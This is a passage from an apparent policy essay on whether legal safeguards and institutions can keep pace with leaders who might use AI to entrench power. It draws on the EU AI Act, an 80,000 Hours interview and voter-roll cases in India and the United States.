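Safeguards on AI could use all three protections. Logs that go to every party would also go to the ruling party's allies and to rival factions within it, who have good reason to fear AI that obeys only the leader. No single national parliament can change the EU's AI Act. Enforcement is more vulnerable, because national authorities do much of it and several governments have not yet appointed theirs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. However, the 2026 amendment gave the EU's AI Office, whose officials a Hungarian or Polish government can't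 dismiss, sole authority over AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. It argues that a leader can't remove some of them alone, such as contract terms that a company builds into its software, but this protection is weak when another supplier is available. Forethought argues more persuasively that a safeguard is harder to abolish quietly if it has few drawbacks and a well-understood purpose, and that some leaders will never try to entrench themselves if they don't see an easy opportunity.

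### Are institutions too slow?

In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rose Hadshar argues more generally that laws, courts and social norms developed over centuries to restrain people who work at human speed. She says a leader who can direct a vast AI workforce may be able to get around these restraints before anyone understands what is happening. She adds that she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving.

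Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objects that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, because procurement takes years and existing suppliers resist. The same is broadly true of ministries. Hadshar replies that slow adoption makes her more worried, because an organisation that adopts AI slowly gets little practice in checking it and may then have to adopt a lot at once during a crisis. She cares more about how carefully a government introduces AI than how fast.

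So far, the evidence supports Qureshi's view that governments adopt AI slowly. Most still use it to assist officials, and Power and Jeong cite research that elections are one of the few areas where it is barely used. But slow adoption protects voters only if it slows the executive as much as the institutions that oversee it. A president can order a ministry to install a system, but an auditor has to request the budget to examine it.

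Legislatures can move fairly quickly when they want to, but AI is improving faster. The EU amended the AI Act in about nine months, a pace the Future of Privacy Forum calls swift. If AI keeps improving at its recent rate, the length of the software tasks it can complete will grow nearly sixfold in that time. Much of that progress will make no difference to a ruling party, but a law that lists particular abilities will soon be out of date.

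West Bengal suggests that Hadshar's problem can arise without superhuman AI. Fairly simple software and a fixed election date were enough to prevent India's Supreme Court from keeping up. The case also suggests a remedy, forbidding sudden changes just before a vote. American law already bars states from systematically removing ineligible voters from their lists in the 90 days before a federal election. A rule like this gives courts time however fast the software becomes, as long as judges enforce it. In October 2024, less than a week before the election, the US Supreme Court let Virginia continue removing suspected non-citizens from its lists, although lower courts had ruled that the programme broke the 90-day limit.
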